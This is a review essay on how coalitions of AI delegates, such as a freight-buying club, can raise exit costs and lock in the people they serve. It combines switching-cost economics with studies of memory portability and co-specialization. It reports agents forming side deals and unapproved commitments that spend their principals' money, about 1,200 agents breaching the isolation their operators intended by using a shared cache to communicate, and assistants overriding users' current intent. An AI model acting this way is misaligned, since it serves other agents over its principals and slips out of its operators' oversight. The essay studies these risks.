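# Switching costs and co-specialization: how coalitions of AI agents can lock in the people they serve

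## Coalitions of AI agents, and why permission to leave may not be enough

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as searching, comparing, booking, paying and negotiating. A delegate is an agent that acts for one person or organization, its principal, over a long period. Delegates have begun to reach the general public. Meta's announcement of 8 September 2026, cited in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026), introduced Muse as "the world's first personal AI agent built for everyone". Researchers have also started to test how well such agents bargain. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) covers eighteen kinds of negotiation, including medical bills, rent renewals and the sale of a used item. The other side is an institution in thirteen of them and another individual in five.

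Delegates can also deal with one another, and some may do better in a coalition, a group that pools information, skills or bargaining power under shared rules. A coalition can be as loose as a buying club or so close that its members merge into a single agent. The people behind the delegates, their principals, may then have full permission to withdraw but lose more than they gain by doing so. Economists know this problem from telephones, software and bank accounts.

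### Why delegates might join forces

A group of delegates that buy freight for small importers can fill containers that no single importer could fill. Each member learns what the others paid and which carriers ran late. A carrier could ignore one small customer, but it has to take two hundred seriously. Software can also make promises between members cheap to enforce, for instance by placing a deposit in escrow, where a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they promised.

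The argument that AI agents will find it easier than people do to combine goes back at least to a mailing-list message of July 2008. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and contract enforcement, and they miss some deals because each side keeps information private. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but bear agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run a firm pursue their own ends. Dai argued that two AIs could merge without lasting agency costs by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, verifying it once during construction, and handing over all their information and assets to it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper from Google, describes a less drastic version, in which agents form "Group Agents" much as people form corporations. Hadfield and Koh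 (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, reached a similar conclusion from the economics of the firm. Human companies stop growing partly because people communicate slowly and dislike work, and these limits need not apply to AI agents. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay written in a personal capacity while he led a policy team at Google DeepMind, gave an everyday example in which the agents of 10,000 residents form a bargaining coalition "in a nanosecond" and name a single price for accepting a factory's pollution.

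There are good reasons to doubt the stronger forms of this. When Hammond, Chan and colleagues reviewed the field in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), systems of several advanced agents were still rare, and operators kept many of them under tight control. Hadfield and Koh themselves point out that AI agents lack the identity and registration systems on which human contracts rest. Easy negotiation may not be enough either. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which concerns companies that automate and not AI agents, describes a case in which even free negotiation fails to hold a full coalition together, because each firm gains by breaking the deal and its rivals cannot observe or verify what it does. Delegates that buy freight are better placed because a booking leaves a record, but the same problem would return wherever members promise effort or discretion. According to *Strategic implications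 of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post on merging, an AI that lets a human shut it down or change it would seemingly be unable to merge with one that does not, so a delegate that stays answerable to its principal is a poor candidate for a full merger. But a buying club needs much less than Dai assumed, and it is enough to make leaving expensive.

### The right to leave and the price of leaving

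Ana runs a small import business. Her AI delegate books her freight and knows which of her customers can wait for a late container. It has joined a coalition of 200 delegates that buy freight and negotiate together. A rival coalition of 50 now offers terms worth $600 a month more to her, before any exit cost. Her current coalition's rules let her leave at any time.

That permission is her formal right to leave, which she has however much she would lose by leaving. Rules differ in how freely they grant this right. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, a mathematical study of how groups sign and cancel agreements, Heitzig (2026) distinguishes a rule that requires everybody's consent to end an agreement from one that lets a single member end it. He regards the single-member rule as the realistic one for states, since the Paris Agreement on climate, like most treaties, has a withdrawal clause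 that any party may invoke.

Leaving a coalition may have drawbacks even when a member can do it alone. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) provides a laboratory example in which language-model agents play depositors in a bank run. In one version of the game, a depositor may join a group whose members promise not to withdraw their money. Joining discloses the depositor's true balance to the other members. A member who wants to leave files a request, waits through a three-round ritual during which others may join the exit list, and can withdraw money only from the following round onward. Members who leave may never rejoin. Every member has the right to leave, but the bank may fail before the three rounds are over.

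The exit cost is everything that a principal loses by leaving. The exit rule follows directly: leaving pays only when the gain from the alternative exceeds the exit cost. If Ana expects to gain *g* dollars a month for *T* months, and leaving costs her *C* dollars in total, she should go when

*g* × *T* > *C*.

With *g* at $600, a year of better terms is worth $7,200 (leaving interest aside), so an exit cost of $5,000 would not hold her, but one of $10,000 would unless she trusted the new terms to last for about seventeen months. That trust matters a good deal because contracts often cover only the present while the buyer is choosing a supplier for years, as Farrell and Klemperer (2006) observed in *Coordination and Lock-In*, their survey of the economics of such markets. Ana would pay much of the exit cost early, for a gain that arrives month by month and may stop.

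A principal is locked in when they would switch to an alternative if moving were free, but stay because the exit cost exceeds the gain. Farrell and Klemperer note that lock-in is "seldom absolute". In Ana's case, a rival offering a gain of $1,500 a month would make up for a $10,000 exit cost in seven months.

The same inequality appears in the theory of climate treaties. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) works through an example with four countries. When leaving costs nothing, every scenario ends with a coalition of only two. The paper then computes the smallest cost that would prevent each possible departure, which is the country's payoff after leaving minus its payoff inside. For some departures from a coalition of three, this cost is 0.143 in the model's units of payoff. The largest is 1.424, for the country that would gain most by leaving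 the full coalition. Once leaving costs at least that much, no country has a reason to leave any coalition, and the coalition of all four becomes stable.

This solves a problem for a climate treaty, but it should worry Ana, because a high enough exit cost keeps a coalition together even when some members have a better offer.

The fact that nobody leaves a coalition does not prove lock-in, though. In Heitzig's model the coalition of all players, once formed, is permanent, even under the rule that lets a single member end it. The proof does not rely on a penalty. Roughly, the players who would want to cancel the full agreement could already have cancelled a smaller one a step earlier, and would not have signed the larger one. Two hundred delegates that stay may be locked in, or they may belong to a good coalition. Telling which requires knowing what their principals would choose without switching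 costs.

### What goes into the exit cost

For a coalition like Ana's, the exit cost has four parts.

Relearning is the time and mistakes it takes before a new arrangement works as well as the old one. For example, someone who changes accountants may spend a tax season explaining things the last accountant already knew.

Specialized value is the value something loses when it leaves the setting its owner shaped it for. A kitchen fitted to one flat is worth a lot there and little in the next. Ana's delegate may have spent a year learning the coalition's booking formats and its way of dividing a shared container, and the rival may use neither.

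Network value is what the presence of the other members adds. A person who moves to a better messaging app loses something if all her friends stay on the old one. Farrell and Klemperer describe such effects as economies of scale for a group of buyers: the surplus available per buyer rises as the group grows. That matters for an offer from 50 members to someone who now belongs to a group of 200. (Whether early accidents can fix a whole market in a poor choice this way is a separate dispute, with the QWERTY keyboard as its standard exhibit.)

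Penalties are what a principal pays for breaking commitments, such as the fee for ending a phone contract early. Ana might forfeit a deposit, or owe compensation for cargo space that the coalition reserved because she promised to ship in the autumn.

These losses occur at different times. Ana pays any penalty once. Relearning is worst in the opening weeks and then fades. The loss of network value may recur every month for as long as the old coalition is more useful, so she has to add it up over the same *T* months as the $600. The $600 is the difference between the terms on offer, so if those terms include the larger coalition's discount, she should not count the discount again as network value. Tips about unreliable carriers do count as network value, because no price list includes them. Some of these losses also tend to grow with the length of membership, so leaving may be cheap in the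 second month but expensive in the second year.

The parts also differ in who controls them. A coalition sets its own exit penalties, and a regulator or a well-advised principal could insist that it have none. But nobody sets the cost of relearning, and no contract can remove it. A coalition could therefore truthfully advertise that it has no exit penalties and still have members who would lose too much by leaving.

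Krier is much more optimistic about the user's position. He writes that a user who dislikes a provider's policies "is not a captive", and that in a competitive market with switching costs close to zero, people will quickly abandon agents that serve them badly. He also expects much weaker network effects than in social media. He may well be right about the choice between companies that sell agents. But Ana could lose her place among the 200 and her deposit whether she kept her delegate or replaced it overnight with an equally good one, and competition between vendors does not directly prevent that.

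### What evidence there is

Nobody has yet observed a long-lived coalition of delegates that serve different principals. Even research on short-lived ones is new. In April 2026, *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* still described the analysis of coalition formation among language-model agents as "conspicuously absent from the literature".

*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment so far. It gave five coding agents separate programming tasks, each with its own deadline and budget of credits, and one shared machine for running code. Before each turn on the machine, the agents placed bids, could send private messages, and voted on the order. The prompts told them to decide mainly by the bids. Four recent models still formed standing agreements between particular agents, in 10% to 27% of rounds depending on the model. In 1% to 11% of rounds, an agent gave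 up a better option out of loyalty to such an agreement. Four older or lighter models did neither. When the researchers removed memory from GLM-5.3, the model that formed coalitions most often, the share of rounds with a coalition fell from 27% to zero.

One agent, while keeping an earlier deal at its own expense, wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". That is admirable in a person who pays for her own promises, but an agent that reasons this way spends its principal's money. Kumar and colleagues also warn of commitments that principals never approved. Ana's exit cost could include a penalty for a promise she didn't know about.

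The experiment does not establish lock-in, however. An agent had at most 25 minutes for each task, not counting negotiations, and no run went beyond four tasks in a row. No agent served a principal who had a rival offer, and the researchers did not measure switching costs. Language-model judges sorted the rounds into categories. The ties were also fragile. Late in a run, agents dropped their agreements and bid against one another, although Kumar and colleagues suspect that their design contributed, because the reports after each task encouraged agents to discard whatever had not worked. Over months, ties among delegates might dissolve just as readily, or they might harden once members had shared records and deposits at stake, which the five coding agents did not have.

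Kumar and colleagues describe a larger case from outside the laboratory, in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI turned a shared software cache into a message board, although their operators had meant to keep them isolated. The agents invented their own rules for handling shared files and pressed one another to honour earlier commitments. They worked for one company, so nobody in Ana's position was trying to take one of them elsewhere.

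The best measurements of exit costs come from markets in which people and firms have long paid to change suppliers. They involve real money and many years, which no experiment with AI agents can yet match. But a bank customer does not have a representative that changes its own habits every day to suit the bank. Formal models can include that kind of adaptation. They show what follows if specialized value builds up at a given rate, or if a rival's offer lasts a given number of months, but the rates remain assumptions until somebody observes a coalition for long enough to measure them.

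## Memory and skills: what is lost by starting again with another agent

### Why buyers stay with one seller

A company that changes its bank has to open the new account, tell every customer where to send payments, and find the direct debits that still draw on the old one. Economists call this a switching cost, the cost a user bears when moving from one supplier to another, whatever other users do. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traced it to one source, an investment specific to the current seller that the buyer would have to make again for a new one.

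The investment can be paperwork, as with the bank, or practice, as with a software package that took a month to learn. A seller can also create a switching cost on purpose. For example, an airline that gives free trips to people who have flown enough miles leaves a traveller with something to lose if she changes airline before earning one.

Repeated purchases tie a buyer to a seller because each has to fit the ones before it. Someone who buys a razor will buy blades for years, and the handle takes only one shape of blade. Farrell and Klemperer's survey calls this an economy of scope, meaning that a series of purchases is worth more to a buyer when they all come from one firm, because they work together. If every blade fitted every handle, the switching cost would disappear even if buyers kept the same habits. Klemperer recalls that Gillette repeatedly redesigned its razors to keep rivals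 from selling compatible blades. Because contracts seldom cover the later purchases, a seller can charge more once switching has become costly for the customer.

Only the part of the investment that the buyer must repeat counts as a switching cost. Suppose Ana spent sixty hours over a year teaching her delegate about her business. If a file carries over what took fifty of those hours to teach, she has to spend only about ten hours teaching a new delegate. If the file holds only what she could have retyped in an afternoon, she has to repeat nearly all sixty.

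### What a delegate accumulates

The easiest things to move are the facts and preferences Ana has stated outright, such as which customers pay late and her rule against Friday deliveries. She can copy them as plain text that any model can read, though she may have to restate a few that the copy leaves out.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested how well memory moves between models. They wrote 48 artificial histories and asked 160 questions about each, using random codes as answers so that no model could know them from its training. One language model turned each history into memory, and another answered questions from it. They compared the second model's score with its score when it used memory it had built itself. When the memory consisted of records in a fixed format (a project, the word "deadline", a date), changing the model moved accuracy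 by 0.04 percentage points, well within the margin of error. But a fixed format holds only the kinds of fact its designer foresaw, and it may have no field for a customer's habit of calling every delivery urgent.

The conversation history is the full record of what Ana and her delegate wrote and what the delegate did. If she has a copy, another model can read it, but a year of it may be too long to read at every turn, so agents often search it instead. A common method turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Different embedding models produce incompatible numbers, so a new agent that uses a different one has to rebuild the index from the text. In Goyal and Ray's test, a complete rebuild with a newer embedding model raised accuracy by 11.90 percentage points, while converting half the index raised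 it by only 4.96. A half-converted index produces no error message, so its owner might blame the new agent for failing to recall things.

Many agents also compress the history into notes, which may help or hurt a different model that takes them over. When Goyal and Ray had Qwen and Llama use each other's notes, accuracy rose by 9.91 points in one direction and fell by 13.28 in the other, probably because Qwen took better notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, against 64.5% for Llama's. Averaged over both directions, the loss did not pass the five-point threshold that Goyal and Ray set in advance, so changing models does not always make an agent forget.

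About 80% of the notes' shortfall arose earlier, when a model wrote them, because no reader can recover what the writer left out. Goyal and Ray then tried to repair inherited notes until the new model reached 90% of the accuracy it got from its own notes. They failed in all 48 cases when working from the notes alone, but succeeded in 34 of 48 in one of the two directions when they had the original history. Both models were small, with fewer than ten billion parameters, and the histories were much tidier than a real year of business, so the exact figures may not hold for a commercial assistant, though the advice to keep the raw history probably still applies.

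Learned procedures are the delegate's working methods, such as the steps it follows when customs holds a container. Developers usually store them as written instructions, which Ana could export and another model could read, but the new model may act on them differently. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned in IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier* that even two models from the same provider may react differently to the same prompt, and that a pricing agent might then sell thousands of items at an unexpected price. Kimberly Bloomston, technology chief at the sales software company 6sense, counted instructions "tuned to one model's quirks" among the hardest things to switch. Her company therefore keeps a set of tests to run on any replacement. Ana probably has no such tests, so she would discover the differences only as the new model handled her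 shipments.

Tools and permissions are the delegate's connections to Ana's email, her bank and the carriers' booking systems. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for moving a long-lived agent to a new model or server. The old host stops taking on work and saves the agent's memory, unfinished tasks and workflow states. It may save only references to passwords and other secrets. In that case the new host has to arrange its own credentials, so Ana would have to log in and authorize everything again. This is tedious, but she has little to relearn.

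The Model Context Protocol is an existing standard for connecting agents to tools. According to *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a similar standard for memory, the protocol defines no memory operations. A developer can offer a memory store through it as an ordinary tool in about fifteen minutes, but the distinctions between types of memory are lost, and the rules that govern the store remain outside the protocol.

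Fine-tuned weights cannot move to a different model. Weights are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on the owner's examples. The owner can reuse the examples to train a replacement, but has to pay for the training again. Marshall (2026) reports in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* that PayPal fine-tuned a small model for an agent that helps shoppers. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, partly because the work needs a specialist team and starts over with every new model.

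The last layer is state that only the provider can read. Earendil, a company that builds tools for developers, complains about this layer in *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026). Programs that call commercial models used to exchange only text with them, so whoever kept that text had the whole conversation. Providers now also return encrypted blocks that hold the model's reasoning, summaries of earlier work that only they can decrypt, and references to files on their own servers. When a provider's model searches the web, the customer may see the citations but not the passages that the model read. Some of this content cannot move even between two models from the same company. According to Earendil, Anthropic tells developers that reasoning blocks belong to the model that produced them and should be removed when switching models.

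Earendil's practical test of ownership is whether a user can export the transcript, cancel the old provider's access and have another provider's model carry on, though it does not expect the new model to continue identically. Earendil also concedes that encryption can protect privacy, since OpenAI can return sealed reasoning to a customer without storing it. Losing the sealed reasoning about a booking that arrived last March would matter little to Ana. Losing a sealed summary of the whole year would be serious if it were her only record, but minor if her own software had kept the plain transcript.

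### What the import tools carry over

In March 2026 Google gave its Gemini assistant a function for importing saved memories, preferences and personal context from ChatGPT or Claude, according to PhoneArena's *Google Gemini's new tool threatens to pull users away from ChatGPT*. Claude also supports memory import and export, according to an Anthropic announcement that Goyal and Ray cite. PhoneArena warns against expecting a perfect transfer, because assistants differ in how they use the same information.

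These tools work mainly on stated facts, which were already the easiest layer to rebuild. Someone who uses an assistant to draft emails and plan meals may have little else to lose. But stated facts would be a small part of what Ana's delegate has built up. Importing a preference for morning deliveries would not bring over the delegate's carrier logins or its tested routine for customs holds.

A firm has an obvious reason to build an import function, since it helps new customers switch to its product. It has less reason to help them leave, so it is notable that Anthropic supports both import and export. The existence of these functions doesn't show a user how well her assistant will work after the move. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) calls for benchmarks that would test this by checking whether an agent's behaviour stays the same when memory moves between agents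 and storage systems.

### How long companies take to change supplier

The best figures on real model changes come from an October 2026 survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year while keeping the surrounding application. Of these, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of engineering beyond changing the model, 36% said it took more than a month, and 13% found it almost effortless. Performance held up or improved for 55%, while the other 45% had to rework the application or go back to the old model.

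Switching took these companies weeks, even though they changed only one component. The survey did not ask which parts they had to rework. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the storage company Box, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor their software to the first model, and the next one "just maybe acts differently". The figures may understate the typical effort, because a company that looked at the work and gave up would have answered no. On the other hand, a system that serves thousands of customers needs much more checking than one person's assistant.

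Executives who have not yet tried to switch AI vendors seem to expect it to be easier. Zapier surveyed 542 executives at large US companies, and 89% believed they could switch within a month. Of those who had tried, 58% said the attempt failed or took far more effort than they expected, according to Pipeline's *Zapier Survey Finds Nearly 3 in 4 Enterprises Would Face Disruption*. Zapier sells software that connects AI models to other programs, and it tells customers that this lets them swap models without rebuilding the rest, so it benefits when switching looks difficult without its product. The gap between expectation and experience is still believable, because VentureBeat's respondents also reported weeks of work.

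Being unable to switch easily can cost a company money even if it never leaves its platform. Stacklok's *How to thrive in a multi-model world* (2026) argues that companies control their spending by sending each task to the cheapest model that does it well enough, which works only if changing models is cheap. It adds that inside a closed platform, "switching is the one thing that is never cheap". Stacklok is also a vendor, and argues for open platforms.

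In a survey of 1,000 executives in 16 countries by IBM's research institute and Oxford Economics, 71% said that changing their main AI vendor or model would be difficult. But IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports that 91% did not fully understand their dependencies on vendors and models, which means many of the 71% were guessing. Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, made a similar point about agents to IT Brew: "We're just not even sure what we need to migrate."

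All of these respondents work for organizations, and nobody has yet published comparable figures for people with personal delegates. Ana has far less to move than a bank or a drug company, but she has no engineers to move it.

### Memory as an economic asset

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 treat what an assistant has learned about a person as an asset and examine who profits from it. The earlier ones are conceptual. *The Memory Wars* (2025) argues that memory will protect AI companies from competition as network effects protected social media, and that switching will feel like "a cognitive amputation". Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, observe that people forget most of what they say while a company's systems can keep all of it. In one of their examples, a customer disputes a decision and the provider produces archived conversations, but she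 has no comparable record. They expect dependence on a provider's memory to raise switching costs, but offer this as a proposition for others to test.

Chen, Qin and Lin (2026), in *Beyond Provenance*, built a formal model. Its starting point is that anybody can copy a memory for almost nothing, but keeping it true takes continuing work by two parties. The person uses the assistant and corrects it, and the platform improves the software. If *Q* is the stock of useful memory, then

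*Q*(next period) = (1 − *δ*) × *Q*(now) + *Y*,

where *δ* is the share that goes out of date and *Y* is what the two parties add. Chen and colleagues assume that everybody knows exactly where each memory came from and what it is worth, so no problem that appears in the model comes from fraud or confusion.

Tastes drift, so old memories lose value. If a person's tastes in consecutive periods have correlation *ρ*, the personal part of a memory keeps a share *ρ*^(2*k*) of its value after *k* periods. With a monthly *ρ* of 0.95, a year-old memory keeps about 29%. If new memories add value at a constant rate *Y* and the stock loses value at rate *δ*, the stock levels off at *Y*/*δ*, which for the same *ρ* is about ten months' worth of additions. A person who leaves after five years would therefore lose little more than one who leaves after two. Procedures and permissions need not lose value in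 this way.

Old memory can also do harm. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied assistants that let their picture of a user override her current request. In an experiment with 360 participants, the assistant gave some of them a letter that suspended an arrangement instead of cancelling it. Three quarters of those who received the letter sent it, including 11 who said they ultimately intended to cancel. A user whose assistant keeps acting on an outdated view of her might be glad to start again.

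Chen and colleagues also prove that no summary can be worth more for any decision than the full history behind it, because anyone with the history could produce the same summary. For a user who wants to leave, this has a similar implication to Goyal and Ray's repairs. The raw record is at least as valuable as any memory made from it, provided the next agent can process it.

Chen and colleagues' central theorem is that neither ownership by the user nor ownership by the platform leads both to do enough to improve the memory. Suppose that an hour of Ana's corrections makes the memory worth $100 more in total, and that she and the platform split the gain equally. She will correct it only if the hour costs her less than $50, although the correction is worth making at any cost below $100. The platform faces the same problem with its engineering, and no division of the $100 gives both of them all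 of it. Chen and colleagues recommend a division that depends on whose effort improves the memory more.

The most surprising result is that portability shrinks the stock of memory in the long run. In the model, the platform licenses a person's memory to outside buyers, and every use exposes her to some harm. Portability, interoperability and competition widen that use. More people benefit today, but the person is exposed to more harm and so has less reason to keep the memory accurate. This is a real concern for a market in which companies trade profiles of people. It applies much less to Ana, who would be moving her own memory from one delegate to another and could have the old copy deleted. The model's most pessimistic case, in which the person makes no corrections at all under platform control, also assumes that she gets no direct benefit from an accurate memory. Ana does benefit, because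 her containers go to the wrong port if she doesn't correct her delegate.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that platforms have no reason to offer portability themselves. Anthropic's export function is some evidence against this, at least for stated facts. Chen and colleagues tested their methods only on a synthetic economy, where they knew the right answers in advance. Their policy advice depends on how much a user's corrections contribute compared with a platform's engineering, and nobody has yet measured that ratio.

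### Leaving a provider and leaving a coalition

Nearly all of this evidence concerns lock-in to a provider, the company that supplies the model or the assistant. Ana's coalition is not her provider. If she leaves the coalition but keeps her delegate, she also keeps its notes on her customers, its bank login and any fine-tuned weights. But if the coalition required every member to use the same company's agent, perhaps to make shared records easier to read, she would have to change coalition and provider at once.

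Even with her own delegate, Ana might not be able to take everything it learned in the coalition. Chen and colleagues leave memories about two or more people out of their model because one person's consent is not enough to decide who may use them. Most of a coalition's records are memories of this kind, such as which members shipped late and how the group divided a half-empty container. In *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab proposes a portable memory that each user governs, but Ana could hardly govern the records of 199 other businesses. If the coalition keeps the full history and gives each delegate only a summary, she leaves with the kind of memory that Goyal and Ray could not repair.

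Earendil's test can also be applied to a coalition by asking whether a member could export her records, hand back the group's credentials and have her delegate carry on with the rival group of 50. Her delegate would keep its model but have to deal with new booking formats, new partners and new rules for sharing space. None of these surveys covers such a move, and the swaps in VentureBeat's survey replaced only the model.

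## Co-specialization: skills that are worth less outside the coalition

A delegate that works in one coalition for a year picks up habits that fit that coalition. Ana's delegate learns which of the other 199 delegates will give up a place in a container at short notice, and how to phrase its requests the way the group expects. It would keep these habits if she moved to the rival group of 50, but many of them would be useless there.

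### How a choice among many becomes dependence on one

Economists call this property asset specificity. Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), describes specific assets as ones that their owners cannot move to other uses or users without losing productive value. A delivery van has almost no specificity, since any firm that delivers things can use it, but a conveyor belt from a mine to the power station next door has a great deal. Williamson's list also includes brand names and human skills. Some assets, like the conveyor belt, are plainly specific from the start. Others become specific during a contract, and Williamson's example is the skill people acquire by doing the work. Ana's delegate likewise gained its knowledge of the coalition through the bookings, without Ana ever deciding to invest in it.

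When Ana first looked for a coalition, she could choose among many, and her delegate knew none of them. After a year, it knows one of them well. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation" in a 1985 book. In the lecture, he describes how competition among many bidders becomes an exchange between a few parties, both during the contract and at renewal. By then, Ana owes nothing and rivals are free to bid. They can repeat the offers they made a year ago, but those offers are now worth less to her than her own coalition's, because her delegate would have to learn how the rivals work.

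Williamson expects partners in this position to sign longer contracts with safeguards, and to come under one owner if the dependence is great enough. He reports that by 2006 researchers had tested the wider theory more than 800 times, with broadly supportive results. For delegates, the equivalent of common ownership would be the full merger that Dai described.

### What the skill would earn elsewhere

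Suppose that what Ana's delegate knows about its coalition saves her $500 a month in fees and staff time. With the rival group, the same knowledge would save her only $150, because most of it would not apply. The $350 difference is a quasi-rent, which is what an asset earns in its present use minus what it would earn in its next best use.

The rival's terms are worth $600 a month more to her, but at first she would gain only $250 a month by moving, because her delegate's work would be worth $350 a month less in the new group. If the delegate learned the new group's ways at a steady pace over eight months, the total loss would be about $1,400 (half of eight times $350). That loss is part of her exit cost, but it would not keep her from moving on its own, since the better terms would make up for it in less than three months.

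In 1978, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian analyzed hold-up, in which a partner worsens the terms after the investment to capture some of the quasi-rent. They argued that the amount a partner can capture depends on what the next most eager user would pay. If a third coalition used the same booking formats as Ana's, and her delegate's knowledge saved her $450 a month there, the quasi-rent would fall to $50, however long the delegate had spent learning. So a skill that is useless to nearly everyone can still leave its owner safe from hold-up, provided that at least two coalitions can use it. A shared standard for bookings would help Ana more here than a clause confirming her right to leave.

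In a 1986 article on why inventors often fail to profit from their inventions, David Teece distinguished specialized assets, where the dependence runs one way, from co-specialized assets, where it runs both ways. Container shipping was one of his examples. Ships and port terminals had to suit each other, but trucks could switch from containers to ordinary loads at low cost, so shipping lines depended on truckers more than truckers depended on them.

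Ana is in a weaker position than the truckers. Her delegate has adapted to 199 others, while each of them has adapted to her only slightly, and if two other members know the same customs office, her leaving would barely affect the group. Dependence would be more even in a coalition of five where each delegate does something the other four cannot. Large coalitions are more likely to produce lopsided dependence, though both sides may call it mutual.

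### Drilling crews in Texas

One of the most careful measurements of such losses comes from the oil and gas fields of Texas. An oil company, called the producer, decides where and how to drill and hires a contractor to supply the rig and crew. Apart from the depth it can reach, a rig generally has no features that suit it to one field or one producer. Anything specific to a producer and contractor must therefore lie in what their people have learned about working together.

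Kellogg (2009), in *Learning by Drilling*, describes several ways this could happen. The crew gets used to the producer's procedures. The producer's representative on the rig, called the company man, learns what the crew can do. And when a pipe sticks in the hole, he and the rig's foreman solve the problem faster if they have dealt with one together before.

To measure this, Kellogg matched the state regulator's records of wells with weekly reports in which a drill-bit manufacturer's sales staff noted which rig was working for whom. The matched data cover 19,059 wells that 704 producers and 1,339 rigs drilled between 1991 and 2005. He measured productivity in days per well, which averaged 23, because producers save money almost entirely by drilling faster. His statistical model controls for lasting differences between fields, producers and rigs, and for general improvement in technology over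 the years.

A drilling rig that worked for the same producer for a year cut its drilling time by 10%, while one that changed producers often cut it by 3.9%. More than half of what a crew could learn in a year therefore depended on staying with one producer.

Kellogg checked whether long relationships were more productive because good matches last longer, rather than because of learning. Giving each pair of producer and rig its own baseline, so that only changes within a pair counted, barely moved the estimate. Most relationships also seem to have ended because the producer had no more wells to drill, since the producer hired another rig within four weeks after only 12.8% of endings.

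A finer breakdown gives a rough idea of how much speed a rig loses when it leaves a producer. A rig that had spent a year with one producer in one field drilled 10% faster than a rig with no experience. That advantage fell to about 3% if the rig then changed producers but stayed in the same field, and to about 4% if it kept the producer but changed fields. Kellogg treats these figures as suggestive, because the differences were no longer statistically clear once he gave each combination of field, producer and rig its own baseline.

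The loss may not last long. In Kellogg's main model, the gain from joint experience grows logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly, so a new pair that worked together without a break would reach half of a year's gain in about seven weeks. That figure is calculated from the model, and Kellogg did not check it by following individual rigs after a separation. His data also track rigs rather than people. Crew members stay for about a year on average, while foremen often stay for several, so the bond between particular people may be stronger than the bond he measured between firms.

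A skill can be mostly useless to other partners and still save too little money to lock anyone in. Partner-specific learning made the average well 3.8% faster to drill, which saved 0.88 days, or about $9,700 at 2005 prices. Renting a rig for a 23-day well cost around $253,000, so the owner of an unfamiliar rig could have made up the difference by taking roughly $400 off a daily rate of $11,000.

Producers still valued it. They preferred rigs they already knew, and Kellogg argues that ordinary switching costs or good initial matches have difficulty explaining the pattern by themselves. The journal version, Kellogg's *Learning by Drilling* (2011), concludes that both sides contracted in ways consistent with trying to make the most of this learning. Producers usually hired rigs one well at a time, although Williamson's theory might suggest that they would buy them. Kellogg explains that drilling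 comes in bursts, so rigs that move between producers spread the work better. He adds that the learning required no expensive investment in advance, which left little for a long contract to protect. Like the crews, Ana's delegate learned the coalition's habits while doing work that she needed anyway.

Kellogg also looked for learning between producers working in the same field and found no sign of it. People in the industry told him that some producers put confidentiality clauses in their contracts to keep crews from taking their knowledge of a field to a competitor. A coalition could write the same clause for delegates, and the clause would make skills that are useful elsewhere specific to the coalition.

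### Analysts, surgeons and inventors

Studies of individual careers find longer-lasting losses than a logarithm would suggest. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda studied star analysts at American investment banks, those clients had ranked among the best in their field. *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008) reports that stars who changed employers did worse immediately and stayed below their old level for at least five years. An earlier article for managers by Groysberg, Nanda and Nitin Nohria put the average fall in performance at about 20%.

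The size of the loss depended on the move. Analysts who went to an equally capable bank recovered after two years, while those who went to a better bank or took their team with them showed no significant loss. This suggests that a good part of a star's performance depended on colleagues and the bank's resources. Luck probably does not explain the whole pattern. Some analysts may have chosen to leave at the peak of a lucky run, after which their rankings would have slipped anyway, but the same should have happened to those who moved with their teams.

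Surgeons seem to be similar. Kellogg cites a 2006 study by Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano that found evidence that surgical results depend more on a surgeon's experience at the particular hospital than on their overall experience.

The cleanest evidence on teams that lose a member comes from deaths, because nobody chooses them for career reasons. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell used US tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to follow inventors whose co-inventor had died early. They report that eight years after the death, the survivors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down 15%. The effect was concentrated in close-knit teams, and Jaravel, Petkova and Bell attribute it largely to value that partners build up by working together.

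That loss lasted much longer than a drilling crew's would in Kellogg's model. A crew that loses one producer can learn the next one's procedures, but nobody can replace a co-inventor with someone who thinks the same way. It isn't clear which case a delegate would resemble. Ana would lose 199 partners at once, but many of them might run on the same few models as the members of the rival group, so her new partners could work much like the old ones.

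### Agents that do well only with each other

Researchers in multi-agent learning can measure co-specialization directly. They train a group of agents together on a cooperative task and record its score, called the self-play score. Then they combine agents from separate training runs and record the cross-play score. Cooperation with unfamiliar partners like these is called ad hoc teamwork. The gap between the two scores is analogous to a quasi-rent, measured in points instead of dollars.

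Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, use these scores to define a convention. Write *J*(*a*, *b*) for the score when agents *a* and *b* work together. The two follow the same convention if

*J*(*a*, *b*) ≥ min(*J*(*a*, *a*), *J*(*b*, *b*)) − *ε*,

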